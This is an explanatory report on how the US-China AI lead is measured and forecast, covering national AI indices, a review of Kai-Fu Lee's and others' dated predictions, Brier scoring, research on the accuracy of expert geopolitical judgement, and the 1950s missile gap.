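Stanford's 2024 edition measured computing power with the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest supercomputers. That list leaves out most of the private clusters companies use to train their models. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that a Chinese machine, LineShine, took first place in June 2026, ahead of three American ones, but they warn that a place on such a list doesn't establish that a machine is suitable for training AI. The United States still has far more AI compute overall than China.

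The way an indicator's data are collected can also favour a country. The education pillar in Stanford's 2024 edition counted AI degree courses taught in English, but most Chinese universities teach mainly in Chinese. When a country had no figure for an indicator, the team used the median of all the countries. For a total such as the number of companies or papers, the median of 36 mostly smaller countries would be far too low for China. The team knew its coverage was uneven and lowered the weights of the weakest pillars.

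Mixing totals with rates can also give very small and very large countries similar scores. Luxembourg, with well under a million people, scored 26.25 on Stanford's index of economic competitiveness for 2023, close to China's 27.09. Luxembourg did well on rates, such as the share of workers with AI skills, and China did well on totals. Dividing by population changes the overall ranking in Stanford's tool, putting Luxembourg first and the United States third.

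AI investment is hard to compare because the two countries raise money differently. The Stanford tool counts four kinds of investment, from private funding to public offerings, but not the Chinese government's guidance funds. Counting those funds in full would be as misleading as leaving them out, because they pay for far more than AI.

Investment is also an input, so an index that adds it to a count of models counts both the money and what it bought. The Next Web contrasted the 23-fold American lead in private AI investment with the much smaller lead in model performance. An index-maker could treat the extra money as an American strength, or as evidence that Chinese companies use their money better. ISTIC's party secretary, Huang Qi, made the second argument about compute, saying that leading Chinese models got 30.4% more performance per unit of training compute than leading American ones.

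JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a change in China's grid capacity will affect frontier models years before it shows up in a benchmark. An index of inputs can therefore describe a country's potential, the word Ding used for his index in 2018, but it does not measure what the country has already achieved.

### If diffusion matters more than invention

The country that invents a technology first doesn't necessarily benefit most from it. Ding later developed this argument in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argued that the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century mainly because it spread new manufacturing methods through its whole economy, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. On this view, an index that gives most of its weight to top models, elite papers and venture capital measures the wrong things.

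According to JPMorganChase, the US government is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while the Chinese government is betting that cheap models, wide adoption and use in physical machines will matter more. Nobody knows yet which bet is right, but anyone who chooses weights for an index has to take a position.

Most index-makers give diffusion little weight, partly because they lack data. Fattorini and colleagues considered including the share of businesses that use AI, but the surveys covered too few countries. Li and Yin did include adoption, under social impact, which is the one dimension on which China leads. If diffusion counted for a third of a country's strength, their figures could put China ahead overall.

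That would rely heavily on weak evidence. Their listed sources for social impact are a Chinese ministry's adoption surveys and material collected from news sites and social media, with no comparable American survey. They explain China's lead partly by its count of industrial robots, which is a weak sign of AI use. The diffusion argument is a good reason to want better adoption data, but current data can't show who is ahead.

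### Analysts who decline to give one ranking

Some analysts think it is a mistake to add the indicators together. Prabhakar and colleagues compare AI regulation in seven countries and the European Union. They score only the texts of laws and official policies, and tie each score to the provision that supports it. They describe compute, economic strength and talent separately, so a country gets no credit for good policy just because it is rich. They also do not combine estimates of the AI workforce into one ranking, because their sources define AI jobs differently.

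Prabhakar and colleagues' approach raises doubts about the most lopsided result in Li and Yin's table, which gives the United States 89 and China 53 for policy and governance. Li and Yin call the American framework more mature and cite the rapid growth of AI legislation. Prabhakar and colleagues find that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute and relies heavily on voluntary standards, existing agencies and state laws. China has no single AI law either, but it has binding rules on generative AI, synthetic content and labelling. Which country governs AI better is debatable, and a 36-point gap makes the answer look far more certain than it is.

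The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) sorts countries into groups. Business Today's *AI race beyond US, China* reports that BCG's 2026 assessment uses 33 indicators and places the United States and mainland China among its "AI pioneers", along with Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Grouping avoids false precision, but it doesn't show which of the two leaders is ahead, because both are in the same group.

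JPMorganChase examines seven dimensions, from hardware to military use, and argues that no single metric can capture the competition, partly because the dimensions depend on one another. For instance, energy limits how much hardware a country can run, and wide use of models produces data for building the next ones. A weighted sum can't show these links.

Yet the report's scorecard has a row for overall leadership, and the bank concludes that the United States keeps "a meaningful overall lead". Its analysts call the scorecard qualitative and give no weights or numerical score. They must still have judged that American chips and capital outweigh Chinese energy, but a reader who disagrees has no weights to adjust.

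The index-makers' best reply to their critics is that anyone can inspect published weights, unlike the weights in an expert's head. The Stanford tool has sliders that let users set each weight from 0 to 10 and see how the ranking changes. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), Vanessa Parli, its director of research, presents this as the tool's main advantage over other national indices. Someone who thinks education matters more than patents can test whether that changes the ranking, which isn't possible with Kai-Fu Lee's 60-40 estimate.

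The reply has limits, because the default weights are themselves expert judgements. Four senior members of Stanford's team each chose weights, and the tool uses the median. Their choices reflected the quality of the data as well as the importance of each topic. They considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them low weights because the figures covered too few countries.

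Outsiders also need more than the weights to check a ranking. Stanford's 2024 paper names every indicator and its source and gives the formulas, so someone with the data could rebuild the scores. Li and Yin give the weights of their seven dimensions, which is enough to calculate that China would need a 31% weight on social impact, but not to check the figures of 70 and 41 used in that calculation.

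## How have earlier forecasts of the AI lead turned out?

Forecasts can be checked once their date has passed, unlike national indexes, which describe the present. Kai-Fu Lee's best-known forecasts reached their date in 2023. In September 2018, he estimated the balance between the United States and China in each of four kinds of AI and forecast what it would be five years later.

Lee didn't say what the splits measured, so anyone checking them has to choose an interpretation first. They could measure use, meaning whose products people and companies used more at the end of 2023, or technology, meaning whose best systems were better. Lee's numbers were rough, so it makes sense to check only whether he had the right country ahead by about the right amount, and the answer often depends on the interpretation.

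| Wave | Forecast for 2023 (US-China) | Verdict if the split means use | Verdict if it means technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | 40-60 | Wrong | Perhaps right |
| Business AI | 70-30 | Right leader, size impossible to say | Right leader, size impossible to say |
| Perception AI | 20-80 | Probably right | Probably wrong |
| Autonomous AI | 50-50 | Too cautious about China | Too hopeful about China |

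The evidence for most of these verdicts is weak. Some figures come from a few years before or after 2023, and some measure things that AI depends on, such as cloud computing, instead of AI itself.

### Internet AI and business AI

Lee expected China to move from level with the United States to slightly ahead in internet AI. Use of recommendation apps is the natural test. Facebook had about three billion monthly users at the end of 2023. TikTok, the most successful Chinese app abroad, had passed one billion two years earlier, and WeChat's users were mostly in China. By that measure, the United States was still ahead and the forecast was wrong.

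Lee's forecast looks better if it is read as a claim about technology. TikTok's feed was so good at predicting what people would watch next that YouTube and Instagram both built short-video feeds like it. In January 2025 Lee was still arguing that TikTok was "much better than Instagram", The Wire China reported. He has invested in Chinese technology for years, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the copying by YouTube and Instagram is stronger evidence. It shows a Chinese lead in one kind of app, which may or may not be enough to support his 40-60 forecast for the whole wave.

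Lee's argument about data had also weakened by then. In April 2023 he told a former colleague that Chinese people still spent more hours a day on mobile apps than Americans, but that China's internet giants could no longer do whatever they wanted (Evdaimon, 2023). Regulators had stopped the largest apps from buying or crushing smaller rivals, and a new privacy law limited what data the apps could collect. The interview appears in *AI Superpowers*, an article for the investment firm Baillie Gifford that has the same title as Lee's book.

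In business AI, Lee forecast that the American lead would shrink from 90-10 to 70-30. The United States did stay ahead, but whether its lead shrank depends on the figure used. The *Foreign Affairs* article that Minval Politika summarised put the American market for business software at about ten times the size of the Chinese one. That is a split of about 91-9, almost the same as Lee's 2018 starting point, so by this measure China would have gained nothing. The same article reported that American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones. A two-to-one ratio is a split of 67-33, which is close to Lee's forecast.

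Lee had allowed for exceptions within the wave. He told McKinsey Global Institute in 2018 that Chinese companies might be moving ahead in healthcare, where they had access to the data, and in 2023 he still named healthcare as a field where China had the advantage. The difficulty small hospitals had in adopting DeepSeek is evidence against this, though large city hospitals may well be different.

### Perception AI and autonomous AI

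Lee's most lopsided forecast was 20-80 for perception AI. Much of the evidence for it comes from *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, a 2020 Belfer Center essay in which Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned about China's progress. They reported that Chinese teams took the top five places in an international face-recognition contest in 2018, and that the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua controlled a third of the world market for security cameras. They thought the United States had "essentially conceded the race" in face recognition because Americans worried about privacy.

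A split counts only the two countries, so if American companies held less than about 8% of the world camera market, the two Chinese companies' third of that market would alone have been over 80% of the combined total. Speech recognition looks closer. Allison and Schmidt credited iFlytek, a Chinese company, with 700 million users and Apple's Siri with 375 million, a 35-65 split in China's favor.

All of these figures come from the first two years of Lee's five-year forecast. The United States is unlikely to have overtaken China in face recognition after that, so the forecast was probably right about use. Smart speakers and other talking devices are weaker evidence, because American ones sell mostly outside China and Chinese ones mostly inside it, so the sales totals depend on the size of each market.

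The forecast looks much worse when judged by technology. By the end of 2023, OpenAI had released GPT-4, which could answer questions about photographs, and Whisper, which transcribes speech in dozens of languages. These models could do many perception tasks that had once each needed a separate system. In 2018 the best evidence on who led in perception was a face-recognition contest, but by 2023 general models mattered too, and American companies made the strongest ones.

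For autonomous AI, Lee expected the two countries to be level. The clearest figures are for robotaxis. Baidu's service, Apollo Go, carried 821,000 passengers in the third quarter of 2023 (Fortune, 2023) and provided about 839,000 rides in the fourth (Baidu, 2024). Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had passed 700,000 trips for the year by the end of November (Waymo, 2023). That works out at about 280,000 rides a month for Apollo Go and 64,000 for Waymo, a US-China split of about 19-81, so China had done better than Lee forecast.

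Many of Apollo Go's rides still had safety staff in the car, though. In Wuhan, 45% of its orders in the fourth quarter were fully driverless, but the share may have been lower in other cities. Even if all of Waymo's trips were driverless, Apollo Go would have led in driverless rides as long as at least 23% of its rides across all cities had no safety staff. The comparison also leaves out Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that ran driverless cars in San Francisco until California suspended its permits in October 2023, and Chinese rivals such as WeRide, one of Lee's investments.

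China also leads in drones and factory robots. Allison and Schmidt put the Chinese company DJI's share of the world commercial drone market at 70%, and China installs many times more factory robots than the United States does.

If Lee's 50-50 forecast was about technology, one could conclude the opposite, that it was too generous to China. In May 2023, Waymo (2023) said it was the only company offering the public fully autonomous rides across most of a city, 24 hours a day. This is the company's own claim, but round-the-clock service without a driver is a demanding test.

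Lee's reasoning about this wave held up better than his number. He told The Information that China trailed by at least two to three years in self-driving cars, but that the American lead "may very well go away in the next five years" because American officials would be slower to allow the cars on the road. In May 2023, Waymo was still waiting for its final permit to charge for rides in San Francisco, and California stopped Cruise that autumn.

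### Language models and chip controls

Lee also made a simpler forecast in September 2018, reported by The Register, that China would take the lead in AI within five years. If the lead means having the best model, he was wrong. His deadline, September 2023, fell in the middle of the 14 months that Chinese developers took to match GPT-4, the longest lag on record. Baidu had launched a chatbot, ERNIE, earlier that year, but Fortune wrote that it underwhelmed observers.

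Chatbots don't obviously fit into any of Lee's four waves. In his October 2018 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he described deep learning as needing a huge amount of data about "one single domain", such as recognising faces or choosing advertisements. A large language model learns from text on every subject and can do many different tasks. Records of what Chinese people buy and where they cycle, which Lee thought would give China its advantage, are of little use for training such a model. Public text and computing power matter far more. Lee didn't expect anything this general soon. According to TIME's *Kai-Fu Lee*, he wrote in 2018 that human-level AI was still decades away.

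Whether Lee's forecast failed depends on whether language models were a second breakthrough like deep learning. He had assumed that no such breakthrough was coming, and said the United States would probably lead if one came. If language models were that breakthrough, his forecast for China no longer applied and his alternative was correct. If they were deep learning on a larger scale, his assumption held and the forecast was wrong.

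Both positions are reasonable. Language models removed the single-domain limit that Lee himself had described, which sounds like a breakthrough. But they use the same basic method as earlier systems, and Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind them, in 2017, more than a year before his book came out. Counting language models as a breakthrough also makes the forecast very hard to refute, since almost any American success could be called a breakthrough afterwards.

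A clearer omission is that the forecast made no allowance for Washington cutting off the supply of chips. According to Evdaimon, the book had highlighted how critical graphics processors were to AI. But chips weren't among the four things it listed as necessary for an AI superpower.

In April 2023, six months after the Biden administration imposed controls on chip exports to China, he called them a setback that China could overcome. He said a company could usually replace one high-end chip with several mid-range ones or many low-end ones, unless it needed the results instantly. He had investments in 12 Chinese chip companies at the time.

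This forecast has been half right so far. Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models, but weaker chips can substitute for stronger ones only if developers can get enough of them. Justin Lin of Alibaba said in January 2026 that American labs had roughly ten to a hundred times the computing resources of Chinese companies, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers, which left little for research.

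### A verdict from the day before DeepSeek-R1

The best-known judgement on Lee's forecast appeared in The Wire China's *The AI Guru Picks a Side* (2025), a newsletter dated 19 January 2025 that introduced a cover story on his career. In it, Arun Sundararajan, the business professor who called Lee's prediction premature, also said that the United States was dominating in both research and products. The reporter agreed that China's promise had been underwhelming, at least in generative AI. James Andrew Lewis, an analyst in Washington, repeated a story he called apocryphal, in which a Chinese official phones Lee to ask why it was the Americans who came up with ChatGPT.

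The next day DeepSeek (2025) released R1 and described its performance as on par with OpenAI's o1. By February R1 had nearly matched the best American model on Arena.

The article's judgment of "premature" has held up. American models have set every overall record on Epoch AI's index since 2023, and Lee's five years had run out long before the article appeared. The claim that the United States was dominating in products looked weak within a week. Some of the evidence against it was already public, because DeepSeek had released V3, the model on which it built R1, in late December.

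The Wire China also cited the research firm Glass.AI, which estimated that China's AI sector was a quarter of the size of America's and about the same size as Britain's. R1 didn't refute that estimate, because one excellent model doesn't make an industry larger. Sundararajan and the reporter had combined claims about models, companies and research into a single judgement, and R1 overturned only the claim about models.

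Lee had made a new forecast that same week at a conference in Hong Kong, saying that 2025 would be the year of AI apps, in which people would "see China shine again". Before the end of January, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Lee deserves some credit, though "shine" is vague enough that many other events would also have fitted the forecast.

### Other claims with dates

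Lee gave his shortest timescale in a 2018 talk at NYU Tandon, where he said China could overtake the United States in business AI in as few as two years. This hadn't happened by the autumn of 2020. But the forecast is nearly impossible to refute, because "could" and "as few as" make two years only the earliest possibility.

In 2019, after Sinovation had closed its American office, he also forecast that the world would divide into "a parallel universe" in about five years, with roughly half of it using mostly American software and half using mostly Chinese. The two industries did separate, as export controls and investment limits cut many of the links between them. But the split in users was nowhere near even by 2024. People in China are about a sixth of the world's population, and The Wire China found that the country had produced few AI companies known abroad.

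Some of the claims Allison and Schmidt made in 2020 can now be checked. One was a projection they repeated from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited half of AI papers in 2019, in the top 10% in 2020, and in the top 1% by 2025. China now receives the most citations overall, which fits the first prediction. The top 1% prediction looks doubtful, because the Chinese institute ISTIC still finds the United States ahead on highly cited papers at the top conferences. However, that isn't quite the same measure, and papers from 2025 will keep collecting citations for years.

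The two authors also expected the United States to keep its lead in business software, advanced semiconductors and quantum computing until about 2030. More than half that time has passed, and they look right so far about software and chips. They were less accurate about how much chips would matter in AI, writing that "brain power matters more than computing power." Chinese developers now name computing power as their main obstacle.

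In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that America would have no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years and that, in his opinion, the contest was already over. If he meant the best general models, the second claim was wrong, since less than 18 months later GPT-4 put the United States more than a year ahead. But he may have meant defence, where he had worked and where outsiders can check very little. The first claim can't be settled until at least 2036.

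Schmidt had moved in the opposite direction by May 2024, when he said the United States was probably two or three years ahead in AI. Judged by measured scores, that estimate was already too long. A Chinese model matched GPT-4 that month, and according to Recorded Future's data the lag never exceeded six months in the rest of 2024. The release of R1 eight months later made his estimate look even worse. Schmidt may have been thinking of chips or research as well as released models, and a lead of several years was easier to defend in advanced chips.

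His two statements show that an expert can be wrong in both directions within a few years. In 2020 he warned that China was on course to overtake the United States, just before American companies pulled far ahead with language models. He later described a comfortable American lead just before it shrank. Both times he seems to have assumed that recent trends would continue.

### Forecasts that are still open

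Two reports on Lee's book, published in the same month, gave different deadlines for his forecast. The Register quoted Lee as saying "five years", while Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, told readers of Fortune's newsletter that China would overtake the United States "within a decade". A critic can therefore say that Lee's prediction failed in 2023, while a defender can say it has until 2028.

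| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model reaches 161 on Epoch AI's index, the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview (scaling01) | 2026 | March 2027 | Yes, from published scores |
| China overtakes as global leader in AI (Chandler on Lee's book) | September 2018 | September 2028 | Only with a definition of "leader" |
| Chance below 20% that a Chinese company overtakes the American leaders (Justin Lin) | January 2026 | January 2029 to January 2031 | Only with a rule for "overtakes" |
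| China overtakes the United States in applying AI (Allison and Schmidt) | 2020 | 2030 | Only with a measure of use |
| The United States keeps its lead in advanced semiconductors (Allison and Schmidt) | 2020 | 2030 | Yes |
| The United States can no longer compete (Chaillan) | October 2021 | 2036 to 2041 | No |

The forecast in the table's first row will be the first that can be checked. It is the table's only forecast of China's progress that gives both a number and a source for it. Kimi K3 scored 157.33 in July 2026, so a Chinese developer has to gain a little under four points by March for the forecast to come true. Epoch AI sometimes revises old scores, so anyone scoring the forecast would have to decide which edition to use.

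Lin's odds are harder to check than they seem because the deadline and the rivals are both unclear. The deadline is three to five years, so a Chinese company that moved ahead in 2030 would meet the longer limit but miss the shorter one. eWeek attributes the estimate to several researchers and describes the event as overtaking "US AI giants such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind". If passing any one of the big American developers is enough, it may already have happened. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's tests in July 2026, so at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no model ranked above it. If the company has to pass all of them and stay ahead, no Chinese developer has come close.

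Yao Shunyu of Tencent said at the same meeting that the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. He pointed to electric cars, where Chinese companies became world leaders in a fairly short time. He gave no odds, so no outcome could prove his forecast wrong. Lee's forecast of October 2025 is also hard to test, because VentureBeat's report gives no year by which China should dominate consumer apps and robot manufacturing.

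Allison and Schmidt mainly claimed that China was on a trajectory to overtake the United States in the decade ahead, but that the United States could win if it woke up to the challenge. A US lead in 2030 would not clearly refute this forecast, because they could say that the country had heeded their warning.

### Scorecards, and the problem with famous forecasts

Some forecasters publicly check their own predictions. Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks (2024) is his sixth review. He wrote each prediction as "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", and he marks each one as its year arrives. Air Street Press, which publishes the annual *State of AI Report*, reviewed 934 slides from the report's first five years and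 listed which predictions had come true and which hadn't.

Both of these cover AI in general and grade their own authors' predictions. A systematic scorecard for forecasts about the American or Chinese lead is hard to find and may not exist. Many of the forecasts would be hard to score anyway, because their authors specified no measure of the lead and, in some cases, no date.

The forecasts above are a selected sample, because people remember bold claims by famous speakers, so counting how many were right would not show how accurate forecasters were overall. Suppose 100 analysts had made five-year forecasts in 2018, of whom 20 wrongly said China would overtake the United States and 80 correctly said it wouldn't. If journalists had quoted ten of the first group and five of the second, ten of the 15 published forecasts, or 67%, would have been wrong, compared with 20% of all 100. A 2018 forecast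 that America would still be slightly ahead in five years would have been right about the best models, but it would have drawn little attention.

Journalists also pick which forecasts to revisit. They revisited Lee's after ChatGPT because American success made it look foolish. If R1 had come out a year earlier, they might have praised his foresight.

Famous forecasters also influence one another, so several similar forecasts may provide little more evidence than one. Allison and Schmidt recommended Lee's book, borrowed his comparison of China's data to Saudi Arabia's oil, and made the same distinction between an era of implementation, which would favour China, and an era of breakthroughs, which would favour the United States. Lee had also guided Allison around Beijing's technology district. Their essay's agreement with Lee's forecast is therefore much weaker evidence than an independent forecast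 would have been.

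## How accurate are expert judgements about rival states when someone checks them?

Forecasts of the AI lead are too few, and mostly too vague, to show how often the experts who make them are right. Researchers have scored much larger collections of forecasts about foreign governments, wars and elections, comparing the probabilities experts gave with what happened.

### How to score a probability

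When a well-calibrated analyst gives each of 100 events a 60% chance, about 60 of them happen. An analyst with good resolution, which psychologists also call discrimination, gives high probabilities to most of the events that happen and low probabilities to most of those that don't.

The Brier score reflects both. For each forecast, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square the difference. The score is the average over all the forecasts:

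Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose Anna and Ben each estimate the chances of the same ten events involving a rival state, such as a new missile test this year. Six of the ten events happen. Anna gives every event a 60% chance. Ben gives the first five an 80% chance and the others 20%.

| Questions | Happened? | Anna says | Anna's squared error | Ben says | Ben's squared error |
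|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 each | 80% | 0.04 each |
| 6 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 7 to 10 | No | 60% | 0.36 each | 20% | 0.04 each |
| Average | | | 0.24 | | 0.10 |

Ben does much better, and splitting the score into three parts shows why:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the share of events that happened (the base rate) times the share that did not, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so it is the same for everyone who answers these questions.

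To find the calibration error, we group the forecasts by stated probability and square the difference between that probability and the share of the group's events that happened. We then average the squared differences, giving larger groups more weight. Anna gave every event a 60% chance and 60% of them happened, so her error is zero. All five of Ben's 80% events happened, which gives 0.04, and one in five of his 20% events happened, which gives zero, so his error is the average, 0.02.

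Resolution uses the same groups but compares each one's outcome rate with the base rate. Anna's group matches the base rate, so her resolution is zero. Ben's groups had outcome rates of 100% and 20%, each 40 points from the base rate of 60%, so his resolution is 0.16. His score is therefore 0.02 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.10.

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but she tells a government nothing about which events to prepare for. Ben's probabilities are slightly too cautious but far more useful.

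The Brier score also rewards honesty. If Anna thinks an event has a 60% chance, she can expect a score of 0.24 by saying 60% and a worse score of 0.33 by saying 90%.

Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare because the uncertainty differs. If every event in a set happens, the uncertainty is zero and nobody can show any resolution. For example, a yearly question about whether the United States still held the record on Epoch AI's index would have had the same answer every time since 2023. Someone who said 95% every year would have scored 0.0025 knowing only who was already ahead.

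Measured calibration depends a little on how the scorer groups the forecasts. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, one crowd's calibration error was 0.0043 when the researchers grouped forecasts by single percentage points and 0.0015 when they used steps of five points.

### Canadian intelligence analysts

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from the Canadian unit whose analysts at first resisted adding scores out of ten to their probability words. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked the unit's reports on the Middle East and Africa from March 2005 to December 2011. The 15 analysts had put numbers on their forecasts in internal versions of the reports, but not in the finished versions sent to senior officials. One forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would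 decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

Two experts from outside the division judged what had happened. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both of them judged. Of the 1,514 forecasts in the final set, 94% gave a probability above 50% to something that happened or below 50% to something that didn't.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
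| Anna (invented) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ben (invented) | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Canadian analysts | 0.016 | 0.182 | 0.240 | 0.074 |

The uncertainty happens to be the same in all three rows, so the scores are comparable. The analysts' resolution was 76% of the maximum possible on these events.

Their main fault, like Ben's, was that they were too cautious, especially on questions that were harder or more important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that they could remove most of the calibration error by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by reading 75% as 90% and 90% as certain. They fitted this correction to the same forecasts they tested it on, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it.

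These analysts were experts on foreign states, and their numerical forecasts were usually right. But they forecast events, most of them within about a year, so their record doesn't show that they could have judged how strong one country was compared with another.

Mandel and Barnes had to leave out two groups of forecasts. About 20% of the forecasts with numbers had unclear outcomes, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event precisely enough. The other group had no numbers because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Scoring the unclear outcomes as partly true raised the Brier score only to 0.090, and treating the vague words as 50% raised it to 0.097, so the exclusions didn't create the good result. But most public statements about who leads in AI would have been excluded for the same reasons.

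*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study of 3,622 forecasts, found no support for the idea that the analysts did well because their topics were easy. As in the earlier study, the 2,013 forecasts that researchers could score showed very good calibration and resolution, and the analysts were underconfident.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported much gloomier results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. From the 1980s until 2003, he collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. On average, the experts did slightly worse than they would have by giving each future an equal chance.

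According to Mandel and Barnes, the forecasts of even the best experts in Tetlock's sample explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts' forecasts. Tetlock's experts were overconfident, while the Canadians were too cautious. Experience didn't make Tetlock's experts more accurate, and simple statistical models easily outperformed them.

Tetlock also found that "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas and sources, tended to forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* links this to the foxes' habit of looking at a problem from several perspectives. An expert who predicts the AI race from a single factor, whether data in 2018 or chips in 2026, is reasoning like a hedgehog. A single factor can still be the right one to focus on, and chips may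 be that factor.

Mandel and Barnes suggest that the Canadian analysts did so much better than Tetlock's experts because they were more accountable. Tetlock's experts knew that he would analyse their answers anonymously and in bulk, while the analysts had to defend each judgement to their managers. Another likely reason is that Tetlock chose the questions for his experts, while the Canadian analysts chose what to forecast, so an analyst who had no idea how an election would go could write about something else.

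People who comment on the AI race choose what to predict, like the analysts, but nobody reviews their numbers before publication or scores them afterwards. Tetlock's gloomier study is probably the better guide to their accuracy. It isn't a close match, because the head of an AI company knows things about the subject that few of Tetlock's experts could have known about theirs.

### The forecasting tournaments

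From 2011 to 2015 a research agency of the US intelligence community funded tournaments in which teams competed to forecast world events. The winning team, which Tetlock co-led, recruited volunteers. Tetlock and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, analysed two years of the competition, which covered more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events.

Some of the volunteers were better than others, and their skill was "surprisingly consistent over time", which luck alone wouldn't produce. Forecasters did better if they scored well on reasoning tests, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. Training in probability helped, and so did working in a team that shared information and argued about reasons. Tetlock called the top 2% or so of participants superforecasters.

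People often forecast by analogy, as Yao Shunyu of Tencent did when he compared Chinese AI with Chinese electric cars. The survey of forecasting methods describes a procedure in which experts must also rate how similar each analogy is to the case they are forecasting. In a test on eight conflicts, this procedure raised the accuracy of experts' predictions from 32% to 46%, so they were still wrong more often than right.

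The tournaments suggest that a forecaster's track record is a better guide to accuracy than their job title. Nobody in the earlier table of AI lags has a published record of scored forecasts on the subject, so readers can't judge them this way. Unlike the people in the table, the tournament volunteers had agreed in advance to be scored and gained nothing if the public believed a particular answer.

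Researchers still dispute whether such crowds forecast more accurately than professional intelligence analysts. The US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market, in which employees traded on whether events would happen and the price served as the forecast. A 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner found that the market was more accurate than the agencies' written reports. But the reports contained few numbers, so the researchers asked other analysts to read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, a critical commentary, points out that these estimates closely followed the readers' personal opinions. The readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, and marginally more accurate once they had read the reports.

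Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that intelligence agencies' rules for good analysis have also never been systematically tested to see whether they work. They argue that the rules came from prestigious insiders. They suspect that some of the rules make analysis worse, but offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

### The missile gap

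None of these studies asked experts how strong a rival was. American intelligence agencies had to estimate this in the late 1950s, and a few years later photographs showed them the answer.

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In 1958 American analysts expected the first ten Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1959. They estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 about a year later and 500 within three years of the first ten. The United States planned to have far fewer by then. Politicians called the difference the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in the 1960 presidential election.

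By August 1960 the agencies couldn't settle on one projection, so their joint estimate gave several.

| Source | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, projecting in August 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, projecting in August 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, projecting in August 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number, as historians now put it | About 4 |

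The order of the first three rows matches what each service stood to gain. The Air Force ran America's bombers and long-range missiles, and a large Soviet force was its best argument for buying more of them. The Army and the Navy competed with it for the same budget, so they benefited if the threat looked smaller.

In the same month as the joint estimate, an American satellite returned usable film for the first time. That one mission covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights. Over the following year, satellites photographed most of the areas where analysts thought the missiles might be and found very few launch sites. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50. By then the United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union.

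The services' interests explain their disagreement better than they explain why all of them were wrong. The Army and Navy wanted a low estimate, but theirs was still about 12 times too high. All the agencies had based their estimates largely on what Soviet factories could produce, but Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a handful of their first ICBM, which was huge and slow to prepare for launch, and to wait for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about mass production encouraged the mistake.

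The truth can lie outside the whole range of expert opinions. It did in 1960, when a reader might have thought it must be between 50 and 200 because the experts had such different motives. Estimates of the AI lag from Sacks, Lee, Amodei and others range from about three to ten months, and the true figure could also be outside that range if they all share a mistaken assumption. For example, they might all wrongly assume that the models each country has released are a fair sample of the ones it has built.

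The episode is also a reason to be wary of national indices built on inputs such as chips and engineers, because a country may choose not to build everything it could.

In other ways the AI comparison is easier. Anyone can test an open-weight Chinese model within days of its release, whereas nobody in Washington could test a Soviet missile. Satellites, though, can photograph a data centre but not the model being trained inside it, so a single set of pictures is unlikely to settle the question the way one did in 1961.

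American estimators still made errors after the test. In the mid-1960s they repeatedly projected fewer missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build.

### Forecasts of AI progress

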